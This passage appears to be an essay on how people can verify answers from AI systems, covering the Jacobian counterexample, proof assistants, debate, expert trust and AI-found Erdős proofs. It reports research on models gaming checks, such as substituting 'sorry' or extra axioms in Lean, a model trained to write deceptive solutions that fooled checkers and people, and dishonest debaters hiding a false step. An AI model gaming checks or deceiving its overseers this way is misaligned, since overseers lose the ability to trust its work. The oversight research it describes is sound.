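A cyclist who has forgotten the combination of her four-digit lock needs nearly three hours on average to find it by trying one number every two seconds. If a friend tells her the number, she can check it in two seconds, however he found it and whether or not he is cleverer than she is. When checking an answer is this much easier than finding it, a user can safely accept one she could not have produced herself, once she has checked it. The raters who read a model's arguments for three minutes at a time had no such test, and many of them accepted wrong answers.

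### A counterexample that fits in a post

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. He credited Claude Fable 5 with working on it during the football World Cup final.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and the map that turns (x, y) into (x, y − x²) undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches a tiny region around that point, and it is negative if the map also flips the region over. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere. The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller put forward the general conjecture in 1939 that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another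 polynomial map undoes it.

Proofs of the conjecture were hard to check. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two famous mathematicians of the last century, were among those who claimed one, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, and each time somebody found a subtle error. A counterexample is a much simpler thing to check. Alpöge's map turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers. If u stands for 1 + xy, they are

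first = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, the map must send two different points to the same place, and its determinant must be a non-zero constant. The point (0, 0, −1/4) is easy, because nearly everything vanishes and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, while u and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2:

first = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

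second = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

third = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse map would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points, which no map can do.

The determinant takes more work. It combines nine rates of change, one for each output with respect to each input. Where x and y are both 0, they form the table

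| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 3z | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 0 |

whose determinant is −2 whatever z is. To show that it is −2 everywhere, one has to multiply out the whole expression, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of computer algebra that do so.

Someone who distrusts the algebra can test the determinant with random numbers instead. By Tao's count, the powers in any term of the determinant add up to at most 18. If the determinant were not −2 everywhere, and she picked each coordinate at random from the whole numbers up to a million, the chance of getting −2 anyway would be at most 18 in a million, by a standard result called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Two or three such tests would leave her almost no room for doubt, without her needing to know why the map works.

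Many people have confirmed the result. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that somebody had already checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, by the time he woke up in London the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used a similar program, Isabelle, to verify the determinant and the three points and to prove that the map has no polynomial inverse. They also obtained counterexamples in every dimension above three by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. They make no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026), which uses the map to refute a related conjecture, notes that a person can do the whole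 check by hand.

Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, also accepts the result. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he adds a quicker argument that the map can't be undone. The map's third output is x multiplied by (2 − 3xy − x²z), and no output of a map with a polynomial inverse factors this way.

None of these checks confirms Alpöge's account of how he got the map, because the formula would be just as correct if he had found it himself. Van den Essen observes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, except that he had used AI.

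The gap between finding and checking is enormous here. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three has 360. Multiplied out, Alpöge's map has only whole-number coefficients from −3 to 12. If each of the 360 could take any of those 16 values, there would be

16³⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁴³³

maps to test. Nobody would search that way, of course. Van den Essen shows that a person could have found the map with elementary algebra, by assuming a simple form for the third output and then making the simplest choice at each step. The conditions come down to one quadratic equation with a single solution, and the resulting map is Alpöge's in different coordinates. But he chose that form after looking at Alpöge's example, and he already knew that a counterexample existed. So the algebra was within human reach, and the hard part was probably knowing where to look.

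### When right answers are rare

Checks are usually less reliable than arithmetic. Suppose a system attempts 10,000 hard problems and gets 2% right. A checker passes 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones:

right answers passed = 200 × 0.95 = 190

wrong answers passed = 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

share of passed answers that are right = 190 ÷ (190 + 490) ≈ 28%

The checker's verdicts are correct 95% of the time, yet nearly three quarters of the answers it passes are wrong, because there are 49 wrong answers for every right one. A checker that never passed a wrong answer would raise the share of passed answers that are right to 100%, even if it rejected half of the right answers.

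When right answers are rare, a checker does much more damage by passing wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. For 95% of the passed answers to be right in this example, the checker could pass only about one wrong answer in a thousand. A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would pass about 180 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, so 88% of the answers that passed both checks would be right. But if both checkers miss the same kind of error, the second may pass all 490 wrong answers that the first passed. Training a model on a checker's approval also tends to raise the number of wrong answers that pass, as Wen and colleagues found with their raters.

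One way to get a strict checker is to pick problems whose answers are objects that a program can test, as the Jacobian counterexample was. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this approach is limited because most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, which leaves no object to test. Even when there is an object, somebody has to write a program that can test it. In July 2026 the organisers of one set of open problems removed two of them because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Another set accepts a formula if it agrees with a known number to many decimal places, which is strong evidence but not proof. And if a conjecture says that some object exists and it doesn't, a program that only tests objects can never show that the conjecture is false.

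### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Lean comes much closer to a checker that never passes a wrong answer. The writer states every definition and step in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from what the writer has already proved. This works even when the proof is thousands of lines long and baffling to read, because the check doesn't depend on whether the proof is convincing.

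An AI system might still try to pass without a valid proof. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and a submission could also add the conclusion as an axiom, redefine a term to make the statement trivial, or turn off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used Comparator, a program that Lean's developers maintain. It compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment it runs in, but these are the same for every problem.

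With this checker, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, nearly all from open problems of Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, or 3%, and the other models settled none. If each of Astra's 66 failures had ended in a plausible but false proof, and human referees had accepted 5% of those, there would have been about three false proofs alongside the two real ones. With Comparator, both accepted proofs were right and nobody had to read the failures. At a success rate of 3%, one solution costs about $10,000 in computing, which is practical only because the failures take up no expert's time. In another project, First Proof, about thirty referees had to read 39 submissions written in ordinary mathematical prose, with two or three referees for each.

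Lean can also reject good work. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it formally, often because the argument relies on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. In these conditions, as the arithmetic shows, rejecting good work is a better mistake than accepting bad work.

The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On a line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its edges.) It gives three versions in Lean, all of them well formed:

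- One says what the theorem means.
- One leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty, and so is false, since a function on an empty set attains nothing.
- One says that for every point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as high. This is true of any function at all, because each point will do for itself.

The last mistake is easy to make in ordinary language too. "Somebody in this room is at least as tall as everyone" means that one person is at least as tall as all the others, while "everyone in this room has somebody at least as tall" is true even if each person is matched only with herself.

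*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found such mistakes in a well-known test set. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as stated, for instance because of missing brackets. Other statements were much easier than the originals, and a model that proved the easy version still got full credit. Easy versions are the more dangerous fault, because they again let a system pass without solving the original problem. Suppose a system can solve 20 out of 1,000 open problems, and another 10 have accidentally become trivial in translation. The system will probably prove those 10 too, in which case a third of its accepted proofs will not solve the original problems.

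Sometimes the fault is in the original wording. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open collection of formal problem statements, distinguishes translation errors from cases where the informal statement lacked detail or was not what its author intended. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about the density of a set, which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. Density has several definitions. An AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

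People therefore still have to check the statement, but this is a much smaller job than checking the proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that produced formal proofs of seven theorems connected with Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of Lean. A mathematician who wants to rely on them has to read the seven statements and the definitions they use. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, read every statement translated automatically for the test. For the Jacobian counterexample, Ramos and colleagues also had Isabelle prove that the nine entries in their formal table are the rates of change, so readers don't have to trust the label.

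A mathematician may find a correct proof unsatisfying. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University compares it to a tablet from heaven that says cancer can be cured. These are fair complaints about what people learned from the answer, but they don't affect whether it is right.

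### Questioning someone who knows more

Many questions have neither a short answer to test nor a formal proof. Computer scientists have shown that a weak checker can still check many answers by asking questions.

Suppose a woman is colour-blind and a man tells her that two balls, which look the same to her, are red and green. She holds one in each hand behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and then asks him whether she did. If the balls were really the same colour, he could only guess. He would be right 20 times in a row with probability

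(1 ÷ 2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

If he passes, she knows that the balls differ, although she still can't see the difference. This is an interactive proof, and it works because he can't predict her questions.

The theory measures difficulty by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A checker runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, which roughly means the check is practical. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that such a checker can verify, like the two primes that multiply to give 8,051. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins many board games with perfect play. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that a polynomial-time checker can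 verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by asking random questions of an all-powerful but untrustworthy expert.

Nearly all computer scientists think that PSPACE contains much harder problems than NP does and that finding a solution is often harder than checking one, but nobody has proved either claim.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei replaced the checker's random questions with an opponent. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and his coauthors proved that if both systems play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, while a judge who just reads one system's answer and supporting evidence can decide only problems in NP.

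For example, suppose a board game lasts 20 turns, with two possible moves each turn, and one debater claims that the first player can always force a win, while the other denies it. The game could go 2²⁰, or about a million, ways, too many for the judge to examine. So the debaters play the game, with the one who made the claim going first, and the judge looks only at the final position. The first debater can force a win if the claim is true, and the second can if it is false. One can turn any problem in PSPACE into a game like this, with an ending that is quick to judge.

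The theorem depends on strong assumptions. To play optimally, the debaters may have to explore an enormous number of lines of argument, and the judge must always judge the last step correctly. The problem must also have rules for reducing the large question to a small one that settles it. A debate about whether a town should build a new school has no such rules, and people may disagree about its last step as much as they did about the first.

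Beth Barnes and Christiano described another difficulty in 2020, after running debates between people. A dishonest debater can present an argument of, say, 1,000 steps, one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is wrong but has to guess where the mistake is. If the judge has time to examine only one step, the judge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the error. An honest debater who played optimally would always know which step was false. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids the problem with realistic amounts of computation, provided that the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in how likely each step is. That condition seems reasonable for some arguments, but a long mathematical proof can fail because of one small slip.

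### Trying it with people and models

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue about questions on a story that only the debaters could read. A program confirmed that their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is consistent with the truth being easier to argue for.

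Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a broader test the same year, using models as judges and adding tasks in mathematics, programming and logic. Judges did better with debate than with advice from a single model that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when they couldn't read the source text, but the results were mixed when they had all the information the debaters had.

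That difference matters for the ceiling claim because the judges in the story experiments could probably have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story, so debate was passing on facts. That is useful, but it is weaker evidence that debate lets people judge reasoning that is too hard for them. The 2024 models are also old now, and better debaters might help judges more with difficult reasoning or mislead them more.

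Two more recent studies, both from 2025, don't settle the question. Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19, on which many already held strong views. Debate between two AI advisers made their judgements about 10% more accurate than advice from one, and helped people with mainstream beliefs more than sceptics. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how well a chain of models might supervise a much stronger one, with each model checking the next. When the final system was 400 rating points ahead of the first overseer (in chess, a lead that wins about 91% of the points), the best arrangement they found succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and no more than 14% of the time in three other games, one of which was finding hidden faults in computer code. These rates come from curves fitted to contests between models, and the true rates could be quite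 different. But the large gap suggests that how well supervision works depends a great deal on the task.

A critique is easier to judge than a debate. A reviewer may never find the one wrong line in a 2,000-line program, but if a model points to the line and explains what happens there when the input is empty, she can run that case and check. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write such critiques. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

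A model trained to criticise proofs can learn to give the right mark for made-up reasons. DeepSeek met this problem in 2025 when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to criticise proofs written in ordinary language. The company therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults in each critique were real, and used its verdicts to train the critic. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale up to 1, but the second model also produced those scores, so it would be better to have mathematicians confirm them.

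Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics. They trained a large model to write both correct solutions that a small model would accept and wrong ones that would fool it, while the small model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, the large model's honest solutions became clearer, and people with limited time checked them more accurately. They also became less accurate at checking its deceptive solutions, so the large model's practice at fooling the small model worked on people as well. The large model solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

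### When checking is the harder job

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a 2022 essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, disputes the assumption behind much of this work that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Computer programs show that the assumption does not hold in general. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

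Wentworth's everyday example was a portable air conditioner with a single hose. The machine cools some of the room's air and uses the rest to carry heat out through the hose. Outside air then leaks in to replace the air blown out, and on a hot day that air is warm. Suppose the machine removes 3 kilowatts of heat and the leaks bring back 1. The buyer feels a cold breeze and leaves a good review. She doesn't realize that a third of the cooling is wasted, because she doesn't know to look for it. An engineer who understood the fault could easily have avoided it by adding a second hose to bring in outside air, but the buyer has to notice it in a design that somebody else chose.

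An AI system can make mistakes that its users or raters have no concept of, which is a serious objection to relying on their verdicts. A favourable review of a business plan, a piece of software or a medical opinion shows only that the reviewer didn't notice any mistakes.

One reply is that the customer doesn't have to accept arbitrary answers. No procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, but she can insist on a program that comes with a proof that it stops. She will turn away some good programs, but that loss may be acceptable, as with the rare right answers. Wentworth's argument shows that people can't check everything a system might produce, but the customer only needs some good things that she can check. However, nobody can yet write such a proof for an air conditioner or a business plan.

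Another reply is to test the outcome. The buyer could put a thermometer at the far end of the room and compare how much electricity two machines need to bring it down to 22 degrees. The result would include the effect of the warm air that the single-hose machine draws in, even if nobody had thought of leaks. The US Department of Energy now offers all buyers a similar check, because its official rating for portable air conditioners accounts for this air. Such a test has to measure what the user cares about and give a result in time to be useful. A thermometer won't show that the machine keeps her awake. If a bridge fails after thirty years, or a drug's harm appears after ten, the result comes too late to guide the first people who use it.

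Critiques and debates offer a third way to check an answer. The buyer doesn't need to know about leaks herself if a rival system is set up to point them out, but she then has to judge whether the rival is right.

### A novice between two experts

That was the problem of the philosopher Alvin Goldman in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, from 2001. Two people who seem to be experts disagree, and a novice has to decide which to believe without knowing the subject. The problem is close to Meno's, but Goldman thought it had at least partial solutions. He considered five kinds of evidence:

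- the arguments that the two experts give, including how each answers the other
- whether other experts agree with them
- what qualified people say about their expertise, for instance through degrees and licences
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Experts' arguments help a novice least when the subject is technical, because she can't judge the premises. She can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other avoids them, but this may only show which of them thinks faster. This is a reason to be careful about using debate to judge AI systems, unless the debate ends in something the judge can check, such as whether a quotation is genuine.

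Goldman was also wary of counting heads. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions that are as likely to have one answer as the other. If their mistakes are independent and they agree, the probability that they are right is

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 94%

If the second always repeats the first, it stays at 80%. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he does, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than one. Several chatbots trained on much the same text are somewhere between independent and repeating each other, and a user can't easily tell where.

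Track records are the most promising kind of evidence. Goldman argued that a novice who can't judge an expert's claims when they are made can still use the expert's track record, because a novice can check some of those claims later. Only an astronomer can work out that there will be an eclipse in a certain town on a certain day a century from now, but anybody in the town that day can look up and see whether it happens. Likewise, a patient can tell that a treatment stopped the pain, and a driver can tell that the car now starts.

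A fairly short record can be informative. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and a user doesn't know which of them she is dealing with. She checks ten of its predictions against what happened, and nine were right. The better adviser would have exactly this record with a probability of about 39%, and the worse one with a probability of about 4%:

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) ÷ (0.6⁹ × 0.4) ≈ 9.6 to 1

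If the two were equally likely beforehand, there is now about a 91% chance that she has the better one. She did not have to understand any of the predictions.

Relying on a system's record assumes that the next question is like the earlier ones. It is easiest to keep records on questions with quick and visible outcomes, and a system may do well on those but badly on questions whose outcomes take longer to appear. Its developer may also replace it with a new version, to which the old record applies only in part. Selective publication can also make a poor record look excellent. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Tao's complaint that AI companies and researchers announce their successes in mathematics but not their failures, which is one reason they chose their 68 problems in advance and reported every attempt.

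The better people can check a claim directly, the less it matters whether the person making it stands to gain from it. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude and had good reason to want a striking result. A novice who had only his word for it should take that into account, but she can check the result herself by putting −3/2 and 13/2 into his formula.

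## What have systems found that their users could not have found?

Anyone who knows the rules of Go can work out who won a finished game, so even a weak player can confirm that a program has beaten a champion. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, played five games against AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Strong players usually avoided this so early in the game because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. Professionals commenting on the game wondered whether it was a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied. AlphaGo won that game, and won the match four games to one.

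AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. This part of the program estimated the chance that a person would play move 37 at about 1 in 10,000, so imitation can't explain the move. The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained outperformed the players they learned from by choosing the moves those players made most often. A program that worked only in that way would never have played move 37. AlphaGo played it because it had also trained on games against itself and searched ahead during the match.

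People chose the game and the aim of winning it, but nobody guided AlphaGo during play. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version, was among the first to admire move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's win is only weak evidence that the move was good, since a player can win despite a poor move. A move's rarity doesn't make it good or inhuman either. In the fourth game Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had assigned about the same low probability, and AlphaGo answered it badly and lost.

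### Learning without human games

In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games altogether. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, by David Silver and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and knew only the rules. A single network gave every legal move a probability and forecast the winner. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The program searches ahead from the current position, spending most of its effort on moves that the network favours or that turn out well.
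2. The search produces a new set of probabilities, which are usually better than the network's first guesses because they take account of where the moves lead.
3. The program plays the game to the end against itself, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's and its forecast closer to the result.

The last step makes this quantity smaller, along with a minor term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing:

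loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the forecast, p is the network's probability for a move and π is the search's. Suppose the network gives a move 5%, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and gives it 40%. Training raises the network's probability towards 40%, so the next search considers such moves sooner and can search deeper. This is close to the chess machine that Ashby proposed in 1952, in which wins and losses correct the criteria.

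The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It improved faster at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6.

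In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether chess experts could learn from AlphaZero. They searched its chess network for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of strong human games, and if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions to other such positions, and then tried new ones.

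All four did better in the last round than in the first, though they had seen only moves, without explanation. The study was small and had no group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to the puzzles. It also counted AlphaZero's choices as correct, which is reasonable because AlphaZero plays far better than any of the four. In a larger study of Go, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a modern program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the professionals' decisions had hardly changed for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo.

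### An amateur's Monday afternoon

In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi made a conjecture about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {6, 10, 30} isn't, because 6 divides 30. Erdős had given each such set a score, adding up 1 ÷ (n log n) for every number n in it. The score of {6, 10, 15} is

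0.093 + 0.043 + 0.025 ≈ 0.16

A primitive set can be infinite, so its score can be much larger than this. The conjecture was that if all the numbers in the set are large, the score can't be much above 1, and that any excess shrinks to zero as the smallest number grows. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved this with about 1.399 in place of 1. The conjecture became number 1196 on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems.

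On 13 April 2026 Liam Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes him as a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, who sometimes gave Erdős problems to AI systems to see what would happen. He didn't know the history of this one. The system's answer looked to him like a solution, and he sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge. Barreto realised it was special and told experts.

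Reports differ on what Price typed. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) says he entered the problem "without other information". But in an online discussion posted by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a reader copied a longer prompt from the shared chat. In it, Price told the system not to search the internet, said the task tested its ability to craft novel and creative proofs, and asked for a complete proof or disproof. He repeated at the end that the argument might need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". The system then worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds. The longer version is probably right, because the link beside it leads to the same chat that the mathematicians cite in their later paper.

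The extra sentences contain no mathematics beyond naming the subject, so both versions agree on what matters most here, though the extra sentences may still have helped. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Price and Barreto had found that an earlier model made little headway once they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word their requests as if the problem were easier than it was. Nobody has published a controlled test of this on problem 1196. In the same online discussion, one person tried Price's prompt on ChatGPT's free plan and did not come close to solving the problem, which suggests that the prompt was of little use without the stronger model.

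### The idea in the proof

Imagine a chain of numbers in which each divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain, because of any two numbers in the chain, the smaller divides the larger. Now suppose some random procedure for building chains passes through each number n with probability h(n). The average number of members of the set that a chain meets is the sum of h(n) over the set. No chain ever meets more than one, so the average can't be more than 1:

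sum of h(n) over the set ≤ 1

If h(n) is very close to 1 ÷ (n log n) for large n, this sum nearly equals Erdős's score, and the conjecture follows. The hard part is finding a procedure that gives those probabilities.

Earlier work had implicitly used a simple procedure that goes down from a number by always dividing by its largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. Tao (2026) explains in a blog post, also called *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, that this procedure favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small. By itself it gives only an upper bound of about 1.78 on the score, and Lichtman had needed further arguments to lower the bound to 1.399.

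The new procedure chooses the step at random. From n it moves down to n ÷ q with probability

Λ(q) ÷ log n

where Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. From 12, the possible values of q are 2, 3 and 4:

| Divide 12 by | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 ÷ log 12 ≈ 28% |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 ÷ log 12 ≈ 44% |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 ÷ log 12 ≈ 28% |

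The probabilities add up to exactly 1 because log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12, and the same holds for every number. A chain that starts at 12 can pass through 4 or 6 but never both, so the two chances can't add up to more than 100%. For the primitive set {4, 6}, they add up to 72%. Mathematicians can also reverse the procedure and build chains upwards from 1. These chains pass through each large n with a probability very close to 1 ÷ (n log n), which lowers the bound from 1.399 to 1.

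The von Mangoldt function is a standard tool for studying prime numbers, and random chains are a standard tool for studying sets like these, but nobody had combined them for this problem. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on it had gone slightly wrong at the first step, and that the problem may have been easier than expected.

Tao at first identified the wrong turn as a switch from whole numbers to continuous quantities, and heise online's *Creative solution* repeats this explanation. But in the forum under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, another commenter objected that much of the earlier work had not made this switch. Tao then gave a better explanation, saying that the older arguments tracked little more than a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one uses all of its prime factors. Lichtman had already used the two largest prime factors in his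 earlier proof and had long hoped to include more, but each additional prime made the calculation harder.

So it would be wrong to say that no human could have found this proof, but Price could not have, and by his own account he couldn't verify it either. That makes his case harder than most for a defender of the strict ceiling to explain.

### What the specialists did

Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to understand it. He and Tao shortened it. Math Inc. used its own AI system to write a version of the proof in Lean, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Barreto had said that he would soon be joining OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, but because there is a formal proof, nobody has to rely on his word that the result is correct.

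A proof assistant can't check whether a result is new. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted a solution to Erdős problem 333, which he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. People who knew the literature had to establish that the proof of problem 1196 was new, and Lichtman, who held the previous record, was as good a judge as anyone.

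Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and four others then wrote up the method. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto et al., 2026) uses it to prove several other results, including a second conjecture from 1966 and a corrected version of a conjecture by Banks and Martin. According to the paper's unusually detailed account of who did what, GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proofs of both 1966 conjectures in autonomous runs. For a shorter proof of a theorem Lichtman had already proved, people supplied the chain and suggested two of the key lemmas, and the model helped with the rest. The human authors wrote and reviewed all the final proofs.

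Tao divides such work into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, by which he means explaining it clearly and connecting it with what is already known. Here AI tools generated and verified the proof very quickly, but digesting it was still slow and needed experts. Price had a file he couldn't assess, and the experts' digestion turned it into a paper with his name on it. Another amateur in the online discussion ran the prompt, got an answer in 20 minutes, and wished he knew enough mathematics to tell whether it had worked.

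Recognition on this scale depends on experts having time. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- or 200-page proofs that an AI system has written and checked, and that no human has read or will read. Some of these may be right, but if nobody can confirm it, the people who posted them are in much the same position as the patients who received a correct diagnosis and didn't adopt it.

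### Luck or ability?

Price's success might have been a fluke. Tao pointed out that people were running thousands of copies of these models on Erdős problems and reporting mostly the successes. The published summary of the model's reasoning doesn't settle whether Price was lucky. The model takes up random chains early, drops them, looks for counterexamples and then returns to chains. The summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function, so it doesn't show where the decisive choice came from.

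Tao suggested running the same model on the problem again, without internet access, and reporting every result. The research firm Arb Research gave him the output of ten such runs. He read them quickly and found that eight claimed a proof and two reached no proof. One of the two failures had stopped after two minutes, perhaps because of a fault, and the other runs took between 38 and 67 minutes. Almost all of them used random chains with suitable probabilities, and several reached a slightly sharper result than the original. None gave the von Mangoldt procedure as much prominence as the original did, and two built their chains quite differently.

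Unless many of those eight proofs turn out to be wrong, the model could solve this problem most of the time, and any luck it had on 13 April was in the particular route it took. But the runs don't show how often it would succeed on a problem nobody has solved, because Arb Research chose this one after Price's success.

### A conjecture that most experts believed

Another of Erdős's conjectures, from 1946, is about points on a flat surface. Given n points, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? With 100 points in a row, one unit between neighbours, there are 99 such pairs. A square grid of 10 by 10 has 180. A better choice is to shrink the grid until the distance of one unit is a knight's move in chess, two squares along and one across. There are four directions for such a move, not counting reversals, and each fits into the grid 9 × 8 = 72 times:

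4 × 72 = 288 pairs

In larger grids, some distances occur in many more directions. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a well-chosen grid, and mathematicians generally believed him.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. OpenAI published the result with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on its correctness and importance and simplified the argument. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to one of the best journals without hesitation, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that."

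Here expert readers checked the proof and judged its importance. Within weeks mathematicians had substantially improved on the result, and four people, including Bloom, had used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. It is less clear what guidance the model received. The original paper lists its author only as "OpenAI". Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, complain that companies have not published the prompts and exchanges behind such results, so nobody outside can tell how much people steered the search. The whole exchange behind Price's proof, by contrast, is public.

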